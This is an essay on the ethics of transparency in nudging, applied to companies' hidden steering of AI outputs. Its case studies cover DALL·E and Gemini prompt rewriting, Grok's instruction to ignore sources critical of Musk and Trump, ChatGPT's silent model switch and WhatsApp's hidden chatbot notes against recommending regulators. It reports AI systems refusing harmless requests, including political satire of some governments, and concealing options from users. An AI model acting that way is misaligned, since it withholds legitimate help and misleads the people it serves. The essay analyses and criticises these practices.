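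A company can also choose something between a general announcement and a full account of each use. Ivanković and Engelen point out that a nudger can separately disclose the time and place of an intervention, its goal, the technique, its measured effect and the mechanism that supposedly produces that effect. A fallback message that appears with the answer shows exactly when the intervention happened but may reveal nothing about its goal.

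### Hansen and Jespersen's grid

Hansen and Jespersen think visibility matters more for some influences than for others. They use a common distinction in psychology between automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, and reflective thinking, which is slow and deliberate. In their view, every nudge acts on automatic thinking, but some nudges go on to shape a deliberate choice while others change behaviour without one. They then ask whether people could reasonably be expected to work out the nudge's aim and means from the nudge itself. Pelle Hansen (2017), in *Notes on the Limits of Nudge*, later added that people should be able to work out who is behind the nudge.

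| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflective** | "Look right" painted on a London street. The authority need only answer for a mild disturbance. | A doctor who favours surgery stresses that 90 of 100 patients are alive after five years, not that 10 are dead. The doctor should generally refrain unless this patient consents to the framing. |
| **Automatic** | An airline plays relaxing music during boarding. It should be ready to defend the practice and make complaining easy. | A state registers people as organ donors unless they opt out. It should actively disclose this and perhaps seek general consent. |

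The requirement is strictest in the doctor's case because the patient ends up responsible. She thinks it over and signs the form, so everyone treats the decision as hers, even though the doctor shaped the information she based it on. By contrast, nobody thinks that a person who never saw the donor form made a decision.

The same technique can be transparent or non-transparent in Hansen and Jespersen's grid. They class the donor default as non-transparent but a printer's switch to double-sided printing as transparent, because people can see the change on the printed page. People notice a default much more easily when they see its results.

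They use the transparent examples against Bovens, arguing that a sign such as "look right" works *because* people see it. They suspect that openness weakens a nudge mainly when the nudge pushes people toward something they don't want. That is a fair correction to a claim about all nudges. But a company with a hidden instruction needs to know whether it would still work once revealed, and examples of influences that work in the open don't show that.

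The grid sorts influences on people, but most steering acts on a request or an answer. A technique's place in the grid therefore depends on how the steered answer affects the person who reads it.

System prompts can fall into any of the four cells, depending on the instruction. A hidden instruction to favour the house brand works like the doctor's framing, because the shopper deliberates using information that someone has arranged. An instruction to sound warm influences the reader automatically and usually non-transparently, because she relaxes but, unlike the airline passenger, can't tell whether anyone chose the tone. If the prompt makes the assistant say that it belongs to the shop and that it lists the shop's products first, the influence becomes transparent and reflective.

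Prompt rewriting resembles the donor default when it fills in what the user left open. For example, the woman who asked for a memorial poster gets a mountain she didn't choose. If the app shows her the rewritten prompt beside the picture, the rewriting is more like the double-sided page. If it shows her the prompt before making the picture and lets her edit it, she chooses deliberately. Deleting a name she typed falls outside the grid because it removes an option, while a nudge leaves people's options in place.

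Fallback also takes away an option, the stronger model. But when it happens silently, the user goes on trusting the answers as much as before, without thinking about it. The grid does cover this effect, which makes silent fallback automatic and non-transparent. A notice lets her decide whether to rephrase, check the answer or go elsewhere. To meet Hansen and Jespersen's definition of transparency, the notice must also state the purpose of the fallback, since "a different model answered" reveals only the means.

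Steering vectors are the hardest to make transparent. One that makes a model more cheerful affects the reader's mood, and one that makes it play down a product's faults changes the information the reader uses to make a choice. In both cases the answer looks like any other. Because nobody can read a vector the way they can read a prompt, users have to take the company's word for what it does.

Hansen and Jespersen's demand for individual consent would be unworkable for long system prompts if applied literally. But they accept that someone can present a choice without pushing, as election officials do when they print candidates in random order. The demand therefore applies only to the lines meant to move people toward a particular option. For those lines, showing the influence in the answer is usually simpler than asking permission each time.

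### Can people resist what they cannot see?

One common argument for transparency is that people need it in order to resist. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, set the argument out in order to reject it:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
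3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
4. Therefore, a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what "transparent" means. De Marco and Douglas find four meanings in the literature: the nudger would be willing to defend the policy, the nudger has disclosed it, the person could easily notice the nudge, or the person has noticed it. If "transparent" means that the person could easily notice the nudge, the premise is true almost by definition. Willingness to defend the policy, which is all that Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle requires, doesn't make anyone more aware of the nudge.

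They dispute the second premise. In their example, a chief executive secretly has the company cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. He resists the nudge easily, without knowing that placement affects anyone's choices or that his boss arranged it.

A critic might reply that the snacks never tempted Jacob, so he had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas then introduce Liliana, who is on a diet and is tempted. She reminds herself why she started the diet and leaves the snacks alone, though she knows no more about the nudge than Jacob does.

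Another critic might say that Liliana resisted her appetite, not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. On that definition the second premise is true, since nobody can intend to defy a nudge they don't know about. But the first premise becomes hard to believe, since it would condemn a slight nudge that people easily overrule, merely because they can't form an intention about the nudger. The argument therefore fails under either definition of resistance.

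This is convincing for cafeterias, but Jacob and Liliana have two advantages that AI users often lack. One is that the healthy food is in front of them. De Marco and Douglas distinguish facts about the surroundings, such as where the food is, from facts about the effect of the placement and about who arranged it. Jacob doesn't need to know the effect or who arranged the food, because he can see the food itself. If a shopper's AI assistant mentions the house-brand kettle but not its rival, the shopper can't see that the rival is an option.

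Jacob and Liliana also know what they want, whereas people often ask an assistant for advice because they don't know yet. They have no settled aim that would make them hesitate over a slanted answer. The examples show that awareness isn't *necessary* for easy resistance, but many people would still need it. The debate is also somewhat vague. De Marco noted in a later blog post that writers rarely explain what makes a nudge easy to resist.

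De Marco and Douglas also doubt the weaker claim that openness generally helps people resist. They imagine an employer that enrols staff in a pension by default and tells them the aim is to increase their savings. Staff may take this as advice from someone better informed and become less likely to opt out. An AI company that explained its steering by citing its experts' judgement might likewise strengthen the steering's effect. De Marco and Douglas don't conclude that it is acceptable for nudgers to keep quiet, because there may be reasons for openness unrelated to resistance.

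### What the openness is for

*Transparency and Nudging*, an overview of the experiments, points out that what a company should disclose depends on why it is being open. If it wants to help people resist its influence, it has to tell them before they act. The shopper needs to know that the assistant favours the house brand while she is choosing, and a document published months earlier won't help her much. Ivanković and Engelen think that for weighty decisions, such as buying a house, it isn't enough for people to recognise a nudge afterwards. But Jacob's case suggests that an easy way to avoid the influence can matter more than an explanation of it, so a button that sorts all the kettles by price may protect the shopper better than a paragraph about commissions.

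Consent also has to come beforehand, but it requires a description specific enough for people to decide whether to refuse, and a real chance to do so. A general notice at sign-up could be enough for a default that fills in missing details of a picture, provided users can turn it off. Schmidt warns that consent is different from control. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines giving his partner the key to his candy cupboard on condition that he can have it back at a day's notice. Someone who gives the key away for good has also consented, but no longer has any control. A user who clicked "agree" two years ago is in much the same position if the company has rewritten its instructions every month since.

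Accountability requires records that outsiders can examine: the published text of the rules, dated versions, and samples or totals showing how often each rule took effect. The user doesn't have to see any of this during her chat. Notices in individual chats are poor evidence of a pattern, because if an assistant picks the house brand in nine out of ten near-ties, no single chat will reveal the bias. Publishing records is only a start. *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025) distinguishes disclosing information from making it publicly accessible, and both of these from exposing those responsible to criticism and sanctions.

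It is harder to show that openness has value in itself. Suppose a woman used a companion app that had hidden instructions to keep her talking, and she learns of them a year after she stopped using it. She can no longer resist or refuse, and if the company has closed, she can't hold it to account. Many people would still think the company owed her the truth. A sceptic can answer that they are really objecting to her never having had the chance to consent, and the example can't rule that out. If openness does matter for its own sake, the company owes its users a true general description of what they are using, in a place where they will see it, even if nobody acts on it.

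For most steering, accountability is the strongest of these reasons because it doesn't depend on each user paying attention. When a product gives advice on money, health or politics, the user's ability to resist steering matters as much, and a public archive can't replace telling users before they decide.

### When no neutral option exists

Thaler and Sunstein's general answer to critics of nudging is that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some dish first. Similarly, an assistant has to name some hotel first and answer in some tone, and without its system prompt it would still have the leanings it acquired in training. If every answer influences people, it seems unfair to single out the influences that a company chose.

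Hansen and Jespersen reply that this ignores intention. They observe that everyone must die someday, but that doesn't justify killing anyone. Deliberately arranging a choice to produce a result creates a responsibility that an accidental arrangement doesn't.

The premise is also too strong, because some designs are more neutral than others. Lichtenberg, in *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*, describes an online experiment on organ donation by Johnson and Goldstein. In it, 42% of people agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% chose to donate when there was no default and they had to answer. An assistant can do something similar by asking whether price or location matters more before it lists any hotels. Lichtenberg grants that neutrality isn't always worth having. People may prefer a sensible default for a complicated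 choice, and she may have no preference at all about, for example, the details of a software installation.

Lichtenberg argues that those who exert influence can be required to reveal it, even where the influence is unavoidable. She doesn't expect too much from disclosure, since people who understand an influence may still fail to act on what they know. She also doubts that cafeteria managers must explain the size of their plates. But a list of hotels can disclose how it is ordered in one line, such as "sorted by the commission we earn."

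Unintended leanings are more difficult, because a company can't declare a purpose it never had. It can still test the model, publish which way it leans and by how much, and decide whether to correct it. If the company measures a leaning and keeps it, it can no longer call that leaning accidental. Lichtenberg holds that leaving a choice environment as it is also involves a value judgement.

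## The publicity test applied to four cases

Since 2022, several companies have had to explain their steering of AI outputs to the public. Four of those disputes left enough evidence to ask the five questions about each. Can the company state its rule plainly? What would people be justified in doing after reading it? Can the company defend its aim and method to the people who lose by them? What stays secret, and who can check it? Would people still accept the steering if they learned how their acceptance came about?

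### Diversity terms in image prompts

In July 2022 OpenAI changed how its image generator, DALL·E 2, drew people. It announced the aim in a public notice, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, but didn't explain the technique. When a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system would produce people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That figure shows that the technique worked, but not that users approved of it.

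Users soon worked out that DALL-E 2 was adding words to their prompts, because some pictures contained words that nobody had typed. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research received a picture of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The company declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

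OpenAI disclosed much more with DALL·E 3 in October 2023. In the system card, it reported that people in its trial images had been mostly white, young and female, and that it had tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe people more diversely. It also acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what the user wanted, and that the resulting mix of people might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture". Early versions had sometimes added people to scenes or given human traits to things that weren't human.

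The card shows that OpenAI had a version that followed the company's rule better than the one it launched. OpenAI scored prompts on how closely they matched the behaviour it wanted, and the scores are only useful for comparing versions. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second round of rewriting by another model raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience.

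ChatGPT subscribers could also read the rewritten prompts by clicking on the pictures, as Willison (2023) noted that month. But garbled versions of "ethnically ambiguous" kept appearing in DALL·E 3 pictures. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* collects examples, including one of Homer Simpson. One person who posted such a picture wrote that the developers added the phrase to "every user prompt", and another wrote that it was there to stop hateful imagery. OpenAI's card, published the same week as the first of these posts, describes a narrower practice of rewriting prompts that leave people's characteristics open. The card was accurate, but people puzzled by an odd picture were unlikely to have read a technical document.

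Google added pictures of people to its Gemini chat app at the start of February 2024. Users were soon sharing what Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) described as historically inaccurate images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, blamed two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not specify whether the tuning took place in training, in hidden instructions or in both.

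The aim, the rule and the silence about the rule should be judged separately. The aim is defensible because an image model has to give a firefighter some face even when the prompt doesn't describe one. Without intervention, DALL·E 3 produced mostly white faces, so not intervening would also have favoured some people over others. Publishing the aim doesn't defeat it, because a user who reads that the system varies ethnicity when the prompt doesn't specify one can still ask for a particular ethnicity.

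Google's rule was poor. A workable rule would vary people's ethnicity when both the prompt and the setting leave it open, which a request for a German soldier in 1943 does not. The refusals damaged Google's defence more than the Viking images did, because they stopped users from overriding the rule by specifying an ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should absolutely get one. If users can't, Google has no answer to the people its rule disadvantages. OpenAI's 2022 rule had a milder fault, since weights based on the world's population make little sense for a picture of a village wedding in Finland.

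OpenAI told users the trigger and purpose of its steering in 2022 but withheld the method. Nothing obvious went wrong when its spokesperson confirmed the method. Google explained its steering after the failure, and Raghavan's post mentions no earlier notice. Salvaggio had warned in October 2023 that outsiders can't weigh in on hidden rules "until biased images begin to circulate, after the harm has been inflicted". A published rule might have prompted somebody to ask about Vikings. But Google's own staff could have typed "Viking" before the launch, so Google's silence probably delayed the correction more than it caused the mistake.

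OpenAI therefore passes on aim and method but does badly on secrecy until 2023, while Google fails on its rule. The most serious dissent rejects even OpenAI's pass. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that OpenAI's fix was "a sticking plaster" that made the model seem less biased while the underlying social problem stayed the same. On this view the method works against the aim, because hiding a bias also hides the evidence of it from people who might press for a real repair. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, likewise doubted that changing prompts would be enough without better training data.

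This objection is strong against a secret patch but much weaker against a disclosed one. The DALL·E 3 card showed portraits of veterinarians from before and after the tuning, so readers could see both the bias and the correction. The objection also depends on a company having to choose between patching and repairing, when it can do both. OpenAI kept working on the problem, and its documentation for a later image generator had a section on "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias", which Willison thought Gemini's missteps had inspired.

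### Grok and the sources on Musk and Trump

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a rule with no such aim behind it. In February 2025 users discovered that the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, included an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or President Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk was then working for Trump's administration. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed the instruction on X, the social network Musk owned. Babuschkin's account was that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI had since taken it out. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts open to view because users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok.

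The rule can be stated simply: "When you ask Grok who spreads misinformation, it will disregard sources that accuse our owner or the president." Most people who read that would stop relying on Grok for the subject, and they would be right to. xAI could have defended a similar rule that discounted badly supported accusations against anybody, but this one favoured two named people, one of them the company's owner.

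The rule also does unusually badly on where acceptance comes from. People's trust in an AI company depends partly on what they think of the person who controls it, and some ask the company's chatbot about that person. If a user decided that Musk was reliable after reading Grok's filtered answers, and trusted Grok more as a result, they would hold the kind of belief that Bernard Williams's test discounts.

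On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things, such as baseball. xAI announced the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or give the wording of the instruction.

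The publicity test judges policies, so it is hard to apply to an unauthorised change. xAI could say that it never had a policy of promoting claims about South Africa, and there is no public evidence that it did. But the way a company controls its prompt is also a policy, and few users would accept one that openly let a single employee change what Grok tells everyone on X that same night without anyone else's approval. Babuschkin had described a change of this kind in February, and in May someone could still get round the review. xAI therefore fails the test on its controls, even if it is not to blame for the message.

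Publishing the prompts let outsiders check only part of what steered Grok. In July 2025 they could read a new instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if these were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. The company later attributed the posts to an update in separate code that had been active for 16 hours. By that account, someone who had read only the published prompt would have blamed the wrong text or, at best, found only part of the cause.

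The best argument on xAI's side is that if critics are harshest on the companies whose prompts they can read, other companies will learn to hide theirs. Users caught the February instruction because xAI had left its prompt readable. A rival that concealed the same instruction better would have escaped criticism.

That is a good reason to credit xAI for openness and to suspect that other companies have had instructions just as bad, but it doesn't make the instruction more defensible. Letting curious people read the prompt also falls short of notifying users, since nearly everyone who asked Grok about Musk that month would have had no reason to look for it. Disclosure could not have fixed the source rule, and xAI was right to delete it.

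### ChatGPT's switch to another model

OpenAI's switching of sensitive conversations to a reasoning model in September 2025 is harder to judge, because the company had announced it in advance and had a serious purpose. In late August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with ChatGPT. A week later the company announced the switch, saying that reasoning models applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

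The complaints came when the switching began late that month. Many were from people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model they liked for its warmth. OpenAI had withdrawn it in August and restored it for paying customers after protests, so these people were paying partly for the choice of model. They now found a different model answering some of their messages. OpenAI's Nick Turley replied that ChatGPT would name its model when asked and that the company had mentioned the plan before.

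OpenAI can state this rule, and more or less did: "If your message suggests that you are in distress, a model that we consider safer will answer it, whichever one you picked." But the word "suggests" leaves unclear which messages qualify. The September announcement gave acute distress as its example, while Turley wrote of sensitive and emotional topics, which would include an ordinary message about a divorce. A user who had read the announcement carefully could still have been surprised when a different model answered such a message.

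Some people who read the rule would start to write more guardedly to keep their chosen model, and whether that is justified depends on their situation. An adult who wants to talk about a dead parent with a familiar chatbot has a reasonable complaint, unlike the mafiosi hiding from a police raid. A person planning suicide may also want to avoid the switch, but the switch exists to protect that person. The rule helps people in the second situation most and does a fairly mild wrong to people in the first, so the justified resistance is not enough reason to reject it.

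OpenAI's defence, that it was protecting people in distress, explains why another model should answer but not why the app should go on displaying the model the user chose. A small label naming the model that wrote each answer would have left the protection in place. OpenAI was evidently not keeping the switch secret for safety, since ChatGPT would reveal it to anyone who asked, though people who had missed the announcement and trusted the menu were the least likely to ask.

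OpenAI also couldn't cite the many users who didn't complain as evidence of consent, because people who never noticed the switch had neither accepted nor rejected it. By October the company had changed which model received these messages, so even users who had read the first announcement and were content with it had accepted an arrangement that no longer existed.

A defender of the silent switch can argue that a notice would harm the people the policy exists for. Someone who has just confided thoughts of suicide may take a message about a change of model as a rejection, or as a sign that a machine has classified them as a problem. They might close the app, or learn to leave out the words that trigger the switch. On this argument, preventing that harm matters more than sparing everyone else a mild annoyance.

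OpenAI should take that risk seriously, but the risk is a better reason for a tactful notice than for no notice. The app could show the model's name in small type on every answer, whether or not it had switched models, so that the label would not single anyone out. It could also keep a list of switches that users can consult later. The argument for silence also covers only acute crises. For the wider class of emotional messages, OpenAI's policy was sound, but it could have defended the way it carried out that policy only by admitting that it preferred fewer questions.

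### What WhatsApp's help chatbot was not to recommend

WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, lets people delete their accounts only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number, so someone who has lost either can't do it. In October 2026 Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social media posts, found that WhatsApp's help page on this subject contained text that was written for an AI and that browsers didn't display. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) gives the wording. If people were locked out, the AI was to explain that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and unused ones after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The next instruction was "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

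A second hidden note, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. The AI was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability or refer to privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the user raised them first. Instead, it was to suggest consulting a qualified lawyer. Redact read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless, such as a note that refunds for a paid version go through the app store.

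WIRED reported the findings on 19 October. WhatsApp's spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, told the magazine that the notes were instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot and had become visible through a bug, since fixed. According to Saltman, the company said it wanted these chatbots to focus on helping people with WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". All 102 blocks had disappeared by 18 October, after WIRED's enquiry. Redact has a commercial interest in stories about accounts that are hard to delete, but its account is not the only evidence. The Internet Archive kept a copy of the page from 9 October, and InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that WIRED's journalists checked the archived code themselves.

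Nobody has shown how the chatbot behaved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, a German article for software teams, that Redact did not test this. The chatbot may have followed the notes every time or ignored them. The order about regulators also bars only a recommendation, so the chatbot might have been free to tell a user who asked directly which authority handles complaints. The verdict therefore concerns the instruction, which WhatsApp acknowledged, not harm to a particular user.

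Most of the second note passes easily. WhatsApp could put "This assistant can't discuss legal matters, so please ask a lawyer" at the top of every chat, and hardly anyone would object. Improvised opinions on liability from a language model are a danger to both the user and the company. The ban on mentioning privacy law is harder to defend when a user has cited that law correctly and only wants to know how to make a request under it.

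The order about regulators fails the test. Stated openly, it would read: "If you are locked out and want your account deleted, our assistant will tell you to wait, and it won't suggest that you complain to the authority that supervises us." Users would object because the rule protects the company from their complaints, and anyone would accept that as a justified reason to resist. Breckman's reply doesn't answer this objection. Cornelißen grants that a support chatbot shouldn't assess lawsuits but argues that mentioning that a regulator exists isn't legal advice. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe names the Irish Data Protection Commission and says people may complain to it or another competent authority. The company can't easily argue that this information becomes unsafe advice when its assistant gives it.

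Users also had no notice that the chatbot had a list of subjects to avoid, and no outsider could have reviewed the list until a bug exposed it. A locked-out user who accepted a wait of up to a year, believing it was the only option, might well stop accepting it after learning why the chatbot had offered nothing else.

WhatsApp has a better defence than the one Breckman gave. A complaint to a regulator is slow and probably won't get an account deleted sooner than the automatic process will. A chatbot that serves people worldwide could easily name the wrong authority, or send thousands of people who have lost their phones to an office that can't help them that week. Europeans also keep their rights to deletion and complaint whether or not a chatbot mentions them, and they can read about those rights in the privacy policy.

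These reasons support careful wording, but a flat ban is a poor way to get it. Cornelißen recommends giving the chatbot a fixed answer approved by lawyers, which would deal with the wrong-authority problem and still tell people they can complain. The same article advises teams to write instructions they could bear to read on a front page, which is the publicity test in its hypothetical form. Someone at WhatsApp presumably thought the order about regulators was sensible customer service, but a colleague who had to defend it to a locked-out user might have noticed the problem sooner.

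### Why outputs alone rarely reveal steering

In each of these cases, somebody had evidence beyond ordinary answers: a stray word in a picture, a readable prompt, a page's source code or an executive's explanation. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) shows how much harder it is to detect steering without such evidence. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about speech on its platforms, asked ten commercial models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders, and to give opinions on whether people should support or protest against them.

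The models came from six companies, including Meta, according to the Oversight Board's shorter account, *An Export We Don't Want*. Five of the countries enforced laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five had no such laws or did not enforce them. The researchers sent every request from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal, to systems hosted mainly in the United States.

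The models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. For China the figure was 45%, Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent*. When giving opinions, the models were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger to protesters. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports, for example, that Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand or China's leader.

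The Oversight Board could not determine why the models spared certain governments, so it declined to conclude, as a reader easily could, that the companies had instructed them to. It listed as possible causes biases in the training data, the interaction of different methods for shaping a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, and any mixture of these. Training text from a country where nobody may insult the king will contain few insults to him. General safety training may also have taught a model that protest is dangerous in some places. Either process could produce the same refusal as a secret instruction.

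The refusals are only weak evidence of a hidden instruction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has secretly instructed its model to protect a certain king, and that the model would refuse to write the flyer 90% of the time with the instruction and 80% of the time without it, because of its training. A refusal multiplies the odds of an instruction by 90/80, or 1.125. This raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.28, and the probability from 20% to about 22%. Repeated requests to the same model would help if outsiders knew those two rates, but they know neither.

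Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. Some models told the researchers that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the flyers about Trump or King Charles without mentioning it. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The Board treats such explanations as unreliable and warns that their confident tone may mislead users further about the cause. OpenAI relies on ChatGPT to name its model when asked, and that answer may be unreliable too, unless the app supplies the name from its own records.

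Evidence from other languages suggests that training explains at least some of the pattern. ABC News describes a separate study in *Nature*, which found that ChatGPT answered in English that China isn't generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers attributed such differences to training text that governments had influenced, and found no evidence that governments had set out to change chatbots' output. That finding doesn't rule out hidden instructions in the models the Board tested, but it does show that a politically convenient answer can arise without them.

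Grok shows the same difficulty more clearly. In July 2025, users saw a new version search for Musk's posts before it answered questions about Israel and the Palestinians. The published prompt contained no instruction telling it to do this. After the events of February and May, many people would have guessed that there was another hidden instruction. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, and so had looked for what the company or Musk might have said.

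Regulators face the same gap. In July 2026 the United States Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that train models to distort factual answers "surreptitiously" for ideological reasons. Calvert objects that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Board had data. But the Board's data concern outputs, and enforcing a rule against surreptitious distortion requires proof of what a company did. An investigator would therefore need dated prompts, training records and the company's correspondence with governments. The Board asks companies to publish how they respond to government requests, and to notify users when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer. Companies can disclose only the influences they know about, so the Board also wants them to test for restrictions their models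 have picked up by accident.

The same difficulty limits what we can infer from the four cases. Gemini's tuning came to light because it produced inaccurate images of Vikings, and Grok's May instruction because it affected conversations about baseball. Either might have gone unnoticed for years if it had been done competently. The cases that reach the newspapers are disproportionately clumsy, so we can't use them to estimate how much hidden steering works as its makers intended.

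### The cases against the questions

| | Diversity terms in images | Grok's rule on sources | ChatGPT's model switch | WhatsApp's order on regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Can the company state the rule?** | Yes for OpenAI; Google's lacked a needed exception | Yes | Roughly; "sensitive" is vague | Yes |
| **2. Does it survive justified resistance?** | Yes | No | Yes, on balance | No |
| **3. Are aim and method defensible?** | Aim yes; Google's method no | Neither | Aim yes; unlabelled switch no | Neither |
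| **4. Is the secrecy admitted and checkable?** | Partly for OpenAI; Google explained afterwards | Prompt readable, rule unannounced | Policy announced, each switch hidden unless users asked | No |
| **5. Would acceptance survive an explanation?** | Unknown | Doubtful; the rule shaped views of the owner | Unknown; many users could not tell | Doubtful; users heard of one option |

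## Do defaults still work once people are told?

The disputes over Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and WhatsApp show what happens when somebody uncovers steering, but not whether the same steering would have worked on people who knew about it from the start. To find that out, researchers tell some people about an influence, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' choices. They have mostly done this with defaults, partly to test Bovens's conjecture that such techniques work best when people don't know about them.

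These experiments can measure take-up and the default effect. Take-up is the share of people who end up with the preselected option. The default effect is the gap between that share and the share who pick the same option when it isn't preselected. A notice that lowers both shares equally reduces take-up but leaves the default effect unchanged. A company selling an upgrade cares about take-up, while psychologists often report the default effect, so "the default survived disclosure" can be true of an experiment in which disclosure reduced sales.

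### A warning on a medical form

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) studied advance directives, forms on which people state which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average. The article gives both 758 and 1,027 as the number of participants. Each completed a hypothetical directive online, stating a general goal and then accepting or declining five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. On some forms the pre-ticked answers favoured comfort, and on others they favoured prolonging life.

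Some participants read a notice before they started, explaining that the research was about defaults, that one group's forms would have the answers for relieving pain already ticked and the other group's the answers for living as long as possible, and that anyone could choose differently. The others learned this only after they had finished.

Among people who had not read the warning, 46.9% of answers about treatments favoured comfort when comfort was the default, against 30.2% when prolonging life was, a default effect of about 17 percentage points. Among people who had read it, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, an effect of just under 10 points. This effect was more than two-fifths smaller than the unwarned group's, and it was statistically reliable only for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments. On the general goal, more than three-quarters of people chose comfort whichever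 option was already ticked, so there was no default effect for a warning to reduce.

The article's summary correctly states that the effect of defaults "persisted", but a reader could easily miss how much smaller it had become. Besides revealing an influence, the warning told people that others had received the opposite default, so they could no longer take the ticked box for expert advice. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that the default would have kept more of its effect if the notice had said that policymakers chose it as the best option. Some of the loss may therefore come from what this particular notice said.

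Afterwards everyone filled in the form again with nothing ticked in advance. By then they all knew about the defaults, yet those who had just found out still favoured comfort in 47.3% or 36.3% of their answers, depending on the default they had started with. The researchers couldn't tell whether the first form had changed how people thought about the treatments, or whether people wanted to be consistent or didn't bother to reconsider.

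### Upgrades, surveys and whipped cream

In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) ran seven experiments with notices that described the default and its intended effect. In one, 363 students imagined joining a social network and decided which personal details to share with whom. On average, they allowed 6.41 of 20 possible kinds of sharing when sharing was the default and 4.81 when it wasn't, and the notice made no detectable difference to that gap. In another, 429 online workers could take up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. They completed an average of 9.56 surveys in total when all of them were preselected and 7.03 when only the first was. The notice again had no detectable effect.

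The researchers also gave free hot chocolate to 210 people at a university. With a sign explaining the default, 90% took whipped cream when it came automatically and 2% took it when they had to ask. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. So few people went against the default that the researchers left this experiment out of their pooled estimate.

That estimate uses Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The default effect was 1.29 with disclosure and 1.16 without, both very large. The difference could easily be due to chance.

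The most useful result for companies comes from an experiment in which 779 people imagined renting a flat. The landlord offered either green upgrades, which a separate group had rated as better for society, or premium upgrades, which that group had rated as slightly better for the landlord's business. Participants chose an average of 8.76 upgrades when the rent included them by default and 4.49 when they had to add them, and disclosure did not shrink that gap. But people who read the disclosure notice chose fewer premium upgrades whether or not these were included by default, averaging 4.88 instead of 6.12, a fall of a fifth. For green upgrades, the averages were 7.85 with the notice and 7.71 without.

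The landlord's default still worked in the psychologists' sense, since he sold more upgrades by preselecting them. But disclosing the default would have reduced his sales of premium upgrades, because the notice showed tenants which options he wanted them to choose, and they held back when he seemed to be the one who benefited.

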